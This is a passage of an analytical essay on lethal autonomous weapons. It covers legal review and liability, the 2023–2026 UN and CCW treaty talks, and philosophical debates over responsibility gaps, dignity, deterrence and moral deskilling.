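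The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its software's output, which would make using it "tantamount to blind firing". The case for requiring users to predict the output is strong, but the case for requiring them to explain it is weaker. Soldiers can rarely explain how they recognise a tank, and a commander may know from thorough tests how often a neural network fails without knowing why. An explanation becomes more valuable when conditions differ from the tests, since it may be the only warning that the network learned to recognise the desert behind the tanks instead of the tanks themselves.

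### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens, dates from 1899. It says that where treaties do not cover a case, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Versions of it appear in the Hague and Geneva Conventions as well as Additional Protocol I, so states that have not joined the protocol cannot dismiss it.

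Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* (2018) that fully autonomous weapons fail the Martens Clause's test of humanity and public conscience, because they cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity and because many governments, scientists and members of the public oppose them. If the clause is an independent source of law, it could forbid a weapon that broke no other rule. On a more cautious interpretation, it only reminds states that a gap in a treaty is not permission, and helps courts interpret unclear rules.

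The cautious interpretation has more support in practice. In 1996, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but could not agree that it or anything else made nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. No international court has banned a weapon based on the clause alone.

Public conscience is also hard to measure. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, about three in five people opposed autonomous weapons. But Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to support these weapons when told that they would protect US troops. The clause is a good reason to make a treaty, but probably not enough to convict someone for using a weapon that no treaty forbids.

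### Who can be held liable

International law holds people and states liable under different standards.

| Who | Basis of liability | Intent or knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or commander who orders or launches the attack | A war crime, such as attacking civilians | Intent or knowledge; some tribunals accept recklessness |
| Superior officer | Failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Actual knowledge, or good reason to know |
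| Developer | Helping someone commit a war crime | Knowledge under some tribunals' rules; a purpose of helping at the International Criminal Court |
| State | A breach of international law by its forces | Usually none beyond what the broken rule requires |

A breach of the laws of war is often not a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, an attack with excessive civilian casualties is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the harm would be "clearly excessive". The United States has not joined the court. In October 2015, a US gunship mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime, and its commander in the region said that the term "war crime" usually applied to intentional acts. But American military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so a crew that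 skipped a required check could face charges even if it intended no harm.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it makes superiors answerable for crimes by their subordinates, and a munition cannot commit a crime. An officer who launches a munition at civilians is the attacker. A superior could still be responsible for failing to stop a crew that kept doing this.

Developers are further from the attack. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, who supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because they knew it was being used to kill people. A company that sells a munition for use at sea has no such knowledge if a customer later fires it into a city. The company would be at greater risk of prosecution if it kept sending updates after seeing videos of massacres carried out with the munition.

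Civil claims against American contractors face other obstacles. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. Iran itself took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

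State responsibility is the best legal response to a death that nobody intended, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if nobody can identify the programmer at fault. It also gives the government a financial reason to care about the design it ordered. But victims usually need their own government to bring the claim, and there may be no court that can hear it.

The United States argues that doctrine and training set standards for holding operators accountable under domestic law. That works if the standards are strict. If the rules allow 20 seconds per target, an officer who takes 20 seconds has complied with them, and a criminal investigation would have more reason to focus on the people who wrote the rules.

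### Whether a missing protection proves intent

A designer may leave out a protection, such as a camera, because it weighs too much, costs too much or breaks down in the cold, so this does not prove that anyone wanted people to die. The omission matters more in court if the designer knew what would happen without the camera.

Suppose tests show that the soldier-hunting munition attacks a surrendering person in 3% of its strikes. A crew member who launches one knows that it probably won't attack a surrendering person, but a general who orders 100 launches knows that at least one such attack is about 95% likely (1 − 0.97^100). Criminal courts normally ask about a particular attack, and knowing of a 3% chance is far from knowing that a protected person will die. Recklessness is easier to show, because it requires only awareness of an unjustified risk. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that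 recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians.

The ban on denying quarter may fit the general's conduct better, because it covers the basis on which an armed force fights as well as individual killings. A prosecutor would still have to show more than a known error rate. Removing a working surrender detector would be powerful evidence, especially if an email showed that it was removed because it left too many survivors. The case would be weaker if an email showed that it was removed because it mistook trees for people.

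Someone might also leave out a sensor to avoid learning that civilians were present. Many legal systems treat such deliberate ignorance much like knowledge if the person strongly suspected the truth. This rule could apply to a commander who suspected that families lived in the apartment block beside the radar and ordered the munition's camera disconnected to avoid recording them. It would be less likely to apply to an engineer who had never heard of the apartment block.

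Under these rules, a state can break the law without any individual committing a crime, and careful people can cause a wrongful death without any breach of the law. Philosophers call the second case a responsibility gap when a machine comes between the people and the death.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 requires a state to decide whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They might approve the radar munition for open water but prohibit launching it over a town. The protocol does not require them to publish their findings, so outsiders often cannot tell what the conditions were or whether a crew ignored them.

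Software makes this process harder because the weapon may change after approval. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again whenever a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning alters how it selects or engages targets. An update that improves recognition of one type of radar might also make the munition more likely to mistake an airport's radar for a military one. Reviewers need tests to find such a change, because nobody can reliably identify it by reading the millions of numbers in a neural network.

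Suppose reviewers want 95% confidence that the munition picks a wrong target in fewer than 1% of its attacks. They need about 300 trials without an error, because a weapon with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99^300). One error would mean running many more trials. If an armed force has ten such weapons and updates each every two weeks, it needs 260 reviews and at least 78,000 trials a year.

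Simulation can make those trials cheap, but a simulated street contains only what its programmers put in it. A state could instead approve a range of changes in advance, rerun fixed tests after every small update, and require a full review when the results move outside that range or the weapon is given a new kind of target. It could also stop weapons from learning after launch, so that the software used in combat is the version reviewers approved. The armed force would lose some ability to adapt during a mission, but without this restriction reviewers cannot establish what the weapon will do.

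Governments have not agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new review. In the transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France and the United States both list this question as unresolved. France also mentions limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and how accountability would work in practice.

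### The treaty talks

The UN General Assembly has shown wide support for action. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* reports that 152 states voted for the assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a second resolution and three voted against it. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third in the assembly's disarmament committee and five opposed it. The United States had voted for the first two but joined Russia in opposing the third. The resolutions are not binding, and states that vote to discuss the problem do not commit themselves to joining a treaty.

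The detailed work took place in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The December 2025 version of that draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would bar states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, but would let them keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

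Human control was one of the main points of dispute. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation rejected the term in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The July draft nevertheless required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for achieving them. It also barred the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, but wanted to add a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ban would forbid the soldier-hunting munition, but the rule would still allow the radar munition, so the residents would depend on the general rules on proportionality and precautions.

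The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and includes prohibitions, risk-reduction measures and provisions on accountability. It calls for both control and human judgement, which Italy's delegate said people could exercise "directly or indirectly". The American delegate praised this part of the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The agreement is progress on vocabulary, but it does not bind states, and "indirectly" could cover a person who only sets a search area.

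In November, the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened during the last night. By about two in the morning of 21 November, the text no longer included a commitment to a protocol, but it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

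The resulting mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said it would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Governments now have time to settle matters such as the review of modified software. But the mandate also lets any state block a binding text at the end, and neither Russia nor the United States has shown much sign of wanting one.

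Supporters of a treaty have another route inside the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that if 65 of the 128 parties agree, they can convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument during the November meeting, so 65 parties may be willing to agree. But the convention requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim a veto at the new conference too.

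States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did over landmines. The convention's members tightened its rules on mines in 1996, but many governments thought the result too weak and agreed a separate ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Members of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also want to leave if they feared an attack, and at first the treaty would bind mainly the states that least wanted to build such weapons.

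## Moral objections and the replies to them

A weapon that breaks no law may still be wrong to build or use. Most philosophers who write on the subject focus on weapons that select people as targets, so a munition that targets soldiers by their shape and body heat is a better test of their arguments than one that targets radars.

### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that in this case there is nobody whom a court could fairly try. His argument has four premises:

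1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically no one who can justly answer for the people it kills.
2. The designers cannot justly answer for them, because a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because only something that people could punish can be responsible, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer.

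Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. On the fourth premise, he adds that if engineers did build a machine that could suffer, losing it would matter as much as losing a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would spare nobody.

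To support the third premise, Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is old enough to make choices but too young to be held responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's militia, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Adults who give weapons to children unfit to use them cannot escape blame by pointing out that the children made their own choices.

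The reply works because Kony could foresee the killings. Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can exist in civilian life, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993 and their parents could not have foreseen it. A commander who had seen a machine spare prisoners in thousands of realistic tests seems more like those parents than like Kony.

Some writers reply that someone can be held responsible even then. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A general who volunteers for this has little reason to call the blame unfair. But the relatives would learn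 only who is responsible, and the general may not know why the machine attacked. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, warns against blaming a "predesignated scapegoat" who could neither understand nor stop what happened.

Michael Robillard objects in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that Sparrow's machine is incoherent. If it makes genuine decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it only carries out decisions that people have made, those people are responsible. Children are a counterexample to the first claim, since they make genuine decisions before they are fully responsible. But current weapons are much more like artillery than like children, and Sparrow accepts that the users of existing systems remain responsible for them.

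### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller think a smaller gap remains. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. Similarly, a weapon might meet a justified standard of reliability and still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 fighters. Simpson and Müller would accept such deaths, so they replace Sparrow's first premise with a test of whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

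Simpson and Müller's test has two conditions. Enemy civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. The side with the robots still gains more, because its own soldiers leave the battlefield. Simpson and Müller argue that civilians whose risk has fallen have no good reason to reject the change just because others benefit more.

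This depends on what would have happened without the robots. Christof Heyns, who investigated extrajudicial executions for the United Nations, pointed out in a 2013 report that if the public would not support sending troops, the alternative to using robots may be not to fight at all. Suppose a human force would expose each civilian to a 4 in 10,000 risk of death, and robots would halve that risk. If the government would certainly fight with robots but had only a 40% chance of fighting without them, having robots would raise each civilian's overall risk from 1.6 to 2 in 10,000, even though the robots would pass the test in every battle.

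### Extending a will or offloading it

Wood (2026) distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which the user offloads it. An example of the first is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations, but may mistake bulldozers for tanks. Its crew can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are indoors. Nobody chooses the individual tank, but the crew has chosen what kind of thing the weapon will attack and where. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the crew is responsible for taking that risk, just as a soldier is responsible when throwing a grenade into a building without knowing everyone inside.

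Wood's main example of offloading is the decision-support system. Officers who start with the software's recommendation tend to reason from it, and automation bias may lead them to pass it on with little judgement of their own. If *+972*'s sources described Lavender accurately, the officers who reviewed its lists had less control over who died than the crew of a carefully confined autonomous weapon would have.

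The distinction also challenges Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Wood imagines someone setting an office thermostat on a day when a colleague who falls ill in the cold is due to visit. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's illness, but the person who set it still controls the temperature and is at fault for forgetting the visitor.

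Wood and Sparrow disagree less than they appear to. Wood excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, and such learning is a large part of why Sparrow's commander loses control. In an earlier reply to another philosopher, Wood (2024) says there will almost always be a human who is obviously responsible for deploying a weapon. Stopping weapons from learning after launch would help keep that true, and it also makes legal reviews easier.

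Enemark doubts that limits set before launch are enough. His example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. It stays within a set area and time, but it apparently cannot avoid harming people who walk up to the radar after launch. Wood could reply that a grenade cannot avoid harming people either. But a grenade explodes within seconds, while a loitering munition may search long after its crew's information has gone out of date.

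Wood also assumes that users act in good faith. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally. By the same reasoning, a munition that ignores civilians can perfectly extend the will of a commander who does not care about them. The distinction helps decide whom to blame, but it cannot show that a ruthless design is acceptable.

### Death without deliberation

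Heyns made a different objection, which would apply even if there were always someone to blame. He argues that taking a life requires a person to deliberate and accept the loss of that life, which a machine cannot do because it has no morality and cannot die. Using a machine to decide whom to kill therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim is an enemy fighter. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes his summary that "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter." Heyns calls this an overriding consideration, which no level of technical performance could outweigh.

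The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion on human rights grounds. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that people have a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force by itself. According to Heyns, Asaro regards all deaths that result from such processes as arbitrary because no one has judged that the people killed should die.

The obvious reply is that bombs and artillery shells do not deliberate either. Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that using autonomous weapons conveys a different attitude towards the enemy than using accepted weapons does. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied, in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), that this difference is illusory. Filler likewise sees AI as continuing a long trend, from artillery to strategic bombing and precision missiles, of increasing the distance between those who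 use force and the people they kill.

Heyns could answer that a gunner's commander has deliberated about the people in a particular trench. But the crew of an autonomous weapon can do the same if they launch it at that trench a minute after seeing who is there. And an artillery officer who shells a road at random times has not thought about any particular traveller. This suggests that the wrong lies in how little thought someone gave to the victims, which varies between uses of the same type of weapon. Heyns and Sparrow partly accept this, since both also apply their objections to landmines.

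People can also deliberate with contempt, as Russian drone pilots did when they hunted civilians around Kherson. A person's careful decision to target those victims gave them no dignity that they would have lost if a machine had decided instead.

Treating dignity as overriding can mean accepting more deaths. If human crews would kill 100 bystanders in a campaign and machines 50, Heyns's view requires using the crews. Yet the 50 extra bystanders would not get the deliberation he wants, because nobody deliberates about killing someone who dies by accident. The dignity argument makes more sense for the people a weapon is meant to kill, and Heyns (2017) limited a later paper to robots that use force against human beings. The argument supports a ban on weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, but not on every weapon that selects a radar or a missile.

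Deliberation also lets a soldier spare someone the law would allow them to kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled that he did not shoot an enemy soldier who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw him as a fellow creature. Heyns fears that replacing soldiers with machines built to meet minimum standards would end such acts of mercy, and Enemark calls this a loss of moral opportunity. Designers could program a weapon to spare half-dressed men, but only if they thought of that case in advance.

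### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins, who are not general defenders of autonomous weapons, argued with Bradley Strawser in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that these weapons raise two moral problems. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get the answer wrong. The second would remain even if the machine always got the answer right.

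They illustrate the second problem with a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets, so his conduct is faultless, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him when a better-motivated soldier is available. A machine has no racist motives, but it has no good ones either, because it lacks the attitudes needed to act for a reason. If a just killing has to be done for the right reasons, a machine cannot carry one out.

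Enemark's evidence supports the claim that rules cannot capture moral judgement. A sensor can detect something the size and shape of a rifle, but a person judges who is carrying it and why. Modern language models weaken this argument because they learn from human examples, including many moral discussions, instead of from hand-written rules. They may still judge badly, as they did in Drinkall's simulations, but whether they do now has to be tested.

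A critic can deny that each killing must be done from good motives. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, lists right intention as a condition for going to war, and discrimination, proportionality and responsibility as conditions for conduct in war. Under that division, the government needs the right intention, and a soldier who follows the rules of conduct from bad motives is a bad person but has done nothing unjust.

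The critic can also say that the relevant reasons belong to the weapon's user, as they do when someone fires a bullet. Jenkins and Purves used this comparison with ordinary weapons against Sparrow, but it also creates a problem for their own argument. They could answer that a bullet, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not select its target. But if the crew has set tight limits for good reasons, those reasons explain why the weapon attacked one vehicle and not another.

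Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat failing to act for the right reasons as a moral drawback that other considerations can outweigh. This makes their conclusion more modest than Heyns's, and easier to defend. Most patients would choose a skilled surgeon who cares only about money over a kind one whose patients die twice as often, and they could still regret the skilled surgeon's motives.

### Machines without fear or anger

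Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues from outcomes. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he wrote that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers because they need not protect themselves, feel no anger, and can combine information from more sensors. They would also avoid the human habit of making new evidence fit expectations, which contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Robots working alongside soldiers could report crimes that fellow soldiers would hide.

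Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey by a US Army mental health team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq.

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

About 10% of those surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

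The survey is good evidence that anger is linked to mistreatment and that many troops would protect a guilty comrade. The respondents had reason to hide their own misconduct, so the true rates may have been higher. The survey's main limitation is that it did not compare soldiers with machines. It also did not measure how often soldiers kill people unlawfully or shoot out of fear.

Heyns accepted part of Arkin's case. A frightened soldier may shoot an unidentified person at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the person attacks. But this benefit comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, so the pilot of a remotely operated robot can also wait before firing.

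To show that autonomy itself is better, Arkin would have to compare an autonomous weapon with soldiers who have the same sensors and protective software. The invented figures below, for 10,000 encounters with possible targets, show why the choice of comparison matters.

| Who selects the targets | Civilian deaths from fear or anger | Civilian deaths from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |
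| An autonomous weapon | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Soldiers whose weapons can veto a shot | 10 | 25 | 35 |

The autonomous weapon does better than unaided soldiers, as Arkin predicts, but soldiers with a veto do better than either. Real figures might differ. They would have to come from similar missions against enemies who try to deceive the weapons, and include every death in the campaign. If cheap machines led an armed force to attack twice as often, the autonomous weapon's 50 deaths would become 100. Heyns and Enemark both worry about such an increase in total violence.

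Arkin's argument therefore supports restraint in design, whoever selects the targets. The features that protect civilians are waiting when identification is doubtful, checking more than one sensor, blocking an unlawful shot and recording what happened. Without these features, an autonomous weapon's lack of anger would not keep civilians safe.

Calm people have also committed atrocities. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that the case for more humane machines rests on an idealised picture of autonomous violence. Someone who kills from a list, without hatred, may kill far more people than a soldier in a rage, and a machine can work through the list faster. Arkin can reply that his governor would reject an unlawful list, but the governor would do so only if the commander left it switched on.

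Enemark adds that soldiers' past conduct is a poor standard because it leaves out how much they could improve. If human conduct declined, a weapon could also get worse and still count as an improvement on soldiers. The survey suggests that armies have some room to improve soldiers' conduct through clearer instructions, without using robots. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the marines did not agree that their leaders had made it clear that they should not mistreat civilians.

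### Building a ruthless weapon that may never be used

Designers might deliberately make a weapon ruthless, hoping its reputation will deter attacks so that it never has to be used. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the morality of such threats in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He began with the common principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. He then described a case in which a government can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. Retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill them for no benefit once deterrence had failed. But forming the intention would probably save many lives and harm nobody.

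Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. But a good and rational person might be unable to intend retaliation, knowing that it would be wrong. Kavka therefore also concluded that good people might sometimes have reason to corrupt themselves so that they could sincerely threaten to retaliate.

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to follow the policy when deterrence fails. He held that someone who accepts the benefits of the threat cannot decide afresh whether to retaliate when the moment comes. His argument was about rationality, so a tyrant's threat could be rational by his test and still be immoral. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he no longer defended carrying out a failed threat when doing so would leave the person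 who made it worse off than if they had never made it.

Kavka's paradox depends on a leader being able to form a terrible intention and still refuse to act on it. A ruthless machine that cannot be recalled removes that second decision. It seems to offer an escape from Kavka's problem because its builders do not have to corrupt themselves, but whoever activates it has done more than form an intention, because they have already exposed people to the risk of being killed.

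In a hypothetical case, an enemy with 100 radars faces munitions that spare civilians, so it places six hostages at each of 20 radars. Those radars help to shoot down aircraft, killing ten aircrew. The attacker then announces that its munitions will ignore hostages. The enemy now places hostages at only two radars, and the munitions kill all 12. The threat has deterred the use of hostages at 18 of the 20 sites, but two more people have died than before. If hostages had remained at only one site, six would have died, fewer than the ten aircrew. But the attacker would have killed those six, who had threatened nobody, to make its threat believable to the enemy.

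In this example, Kavka's leader could make the threat and then spare the hostages, but the machine's owner cannot, and so has to justify their deaths before switching it on. Much of the disagreement between Kavka and Gauthier then no longer matters in practice, because the only human choice left is whether to activate the machine.

Bluffing could achieve the same effect with less danger. The attacker could claim that its munition shows no restraint but build one that spares hostages, since the enemy cannot easily inspect the code. The bluff would fail once the enemy saw a munition turn away. Even if the bluff worked, a threat to ignore surrender would stiffen enemy resistance and break the ban on threatening to deny quarter, which covers insincere threats too.

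If the builders keep the trait secret, it deters nobody, so deterrence cannot justify it. They may still say that they have done nothing wrong as long as nobody switches it on, but they cannot know that nobody will. If the chance that a later commander, government or intruder enables the trait is 2% a year, the chance over 20 years of service is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). Heyns noted that states could also turn autonomous weapons on their own populations. Builders who run such a risk for no good reason have acted wrongly even if, by luck, nobody dies, just as a drunk driver has acted wrongly even if he gets home safely.

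### The people who build and command such weapons

People who work with ruthless weapons may become morally worse without meaning to, unlike Kavka's leader, who corrupts himself on purpose. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous violence dehumanises those who carry it out as well as its victims. Official authorisation and routine make this worse, because a person who follows an approved procedure every day seldom has occasion to ask whether it is right.

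The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that automation could lead to "moral deskilling" in armed forces. People learn courage, mercy and good judgement through practice, and soldiers get less of it if software makes most decisions about force. Officers who have rarely judged hard cases may then be unable to recognise when the software has got one wrong.

Some evidence from medicine fits this pattern. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Finding growths is also a visual skill, and moral judgement may not fade in the same way,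 though officers who review targets on a screen need both.

Other people may suffer because their moral sense remains intact. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how soldiers who work in teams with machines can become entangled in what the machines do. This may lead to moral injury, which is lasting distress from taking part in something that violates one's values. The risk is a reason to doubt the promise that autonomous weapons will protect soldiers from the psychological burdens of killing. An operator who never chose a target may still see pictures the next day of a family the weapon killed, and wonder whether a smaller search area would have saved them.

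Distance may make it easier not to think about whom an attack harms. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. Designers decide what an officer sees, and an officer learns less about an attack from a display that reports only "12 targets serviced" than from one that also shows who died.

Building such a weapon can affect its engineers before anyone uses it. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that ethics has gradually lost standing as computational thinking has spread through human affairs. A team that tunes a munition to ignore surrender has to treat the people the weapon would kill as a source of unwanted delays. Engineers who object may leave, and the next harsh request would then meet less resistance. This is a plausible risk more than an established pattern, and some engineers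 would no doubt stay and argue.

Armed forces can reduce some of these effects without giving up automation. Officers could regularly decide difficult cases before seeing the software's answer, including some where the right decision is to let a lawful target go. Commanders could also require crews and designers to study what happened to the people their weapons hit. Both exercises take time from other work, and a force that wants its weapons to be ruthless has little reason to spend it.
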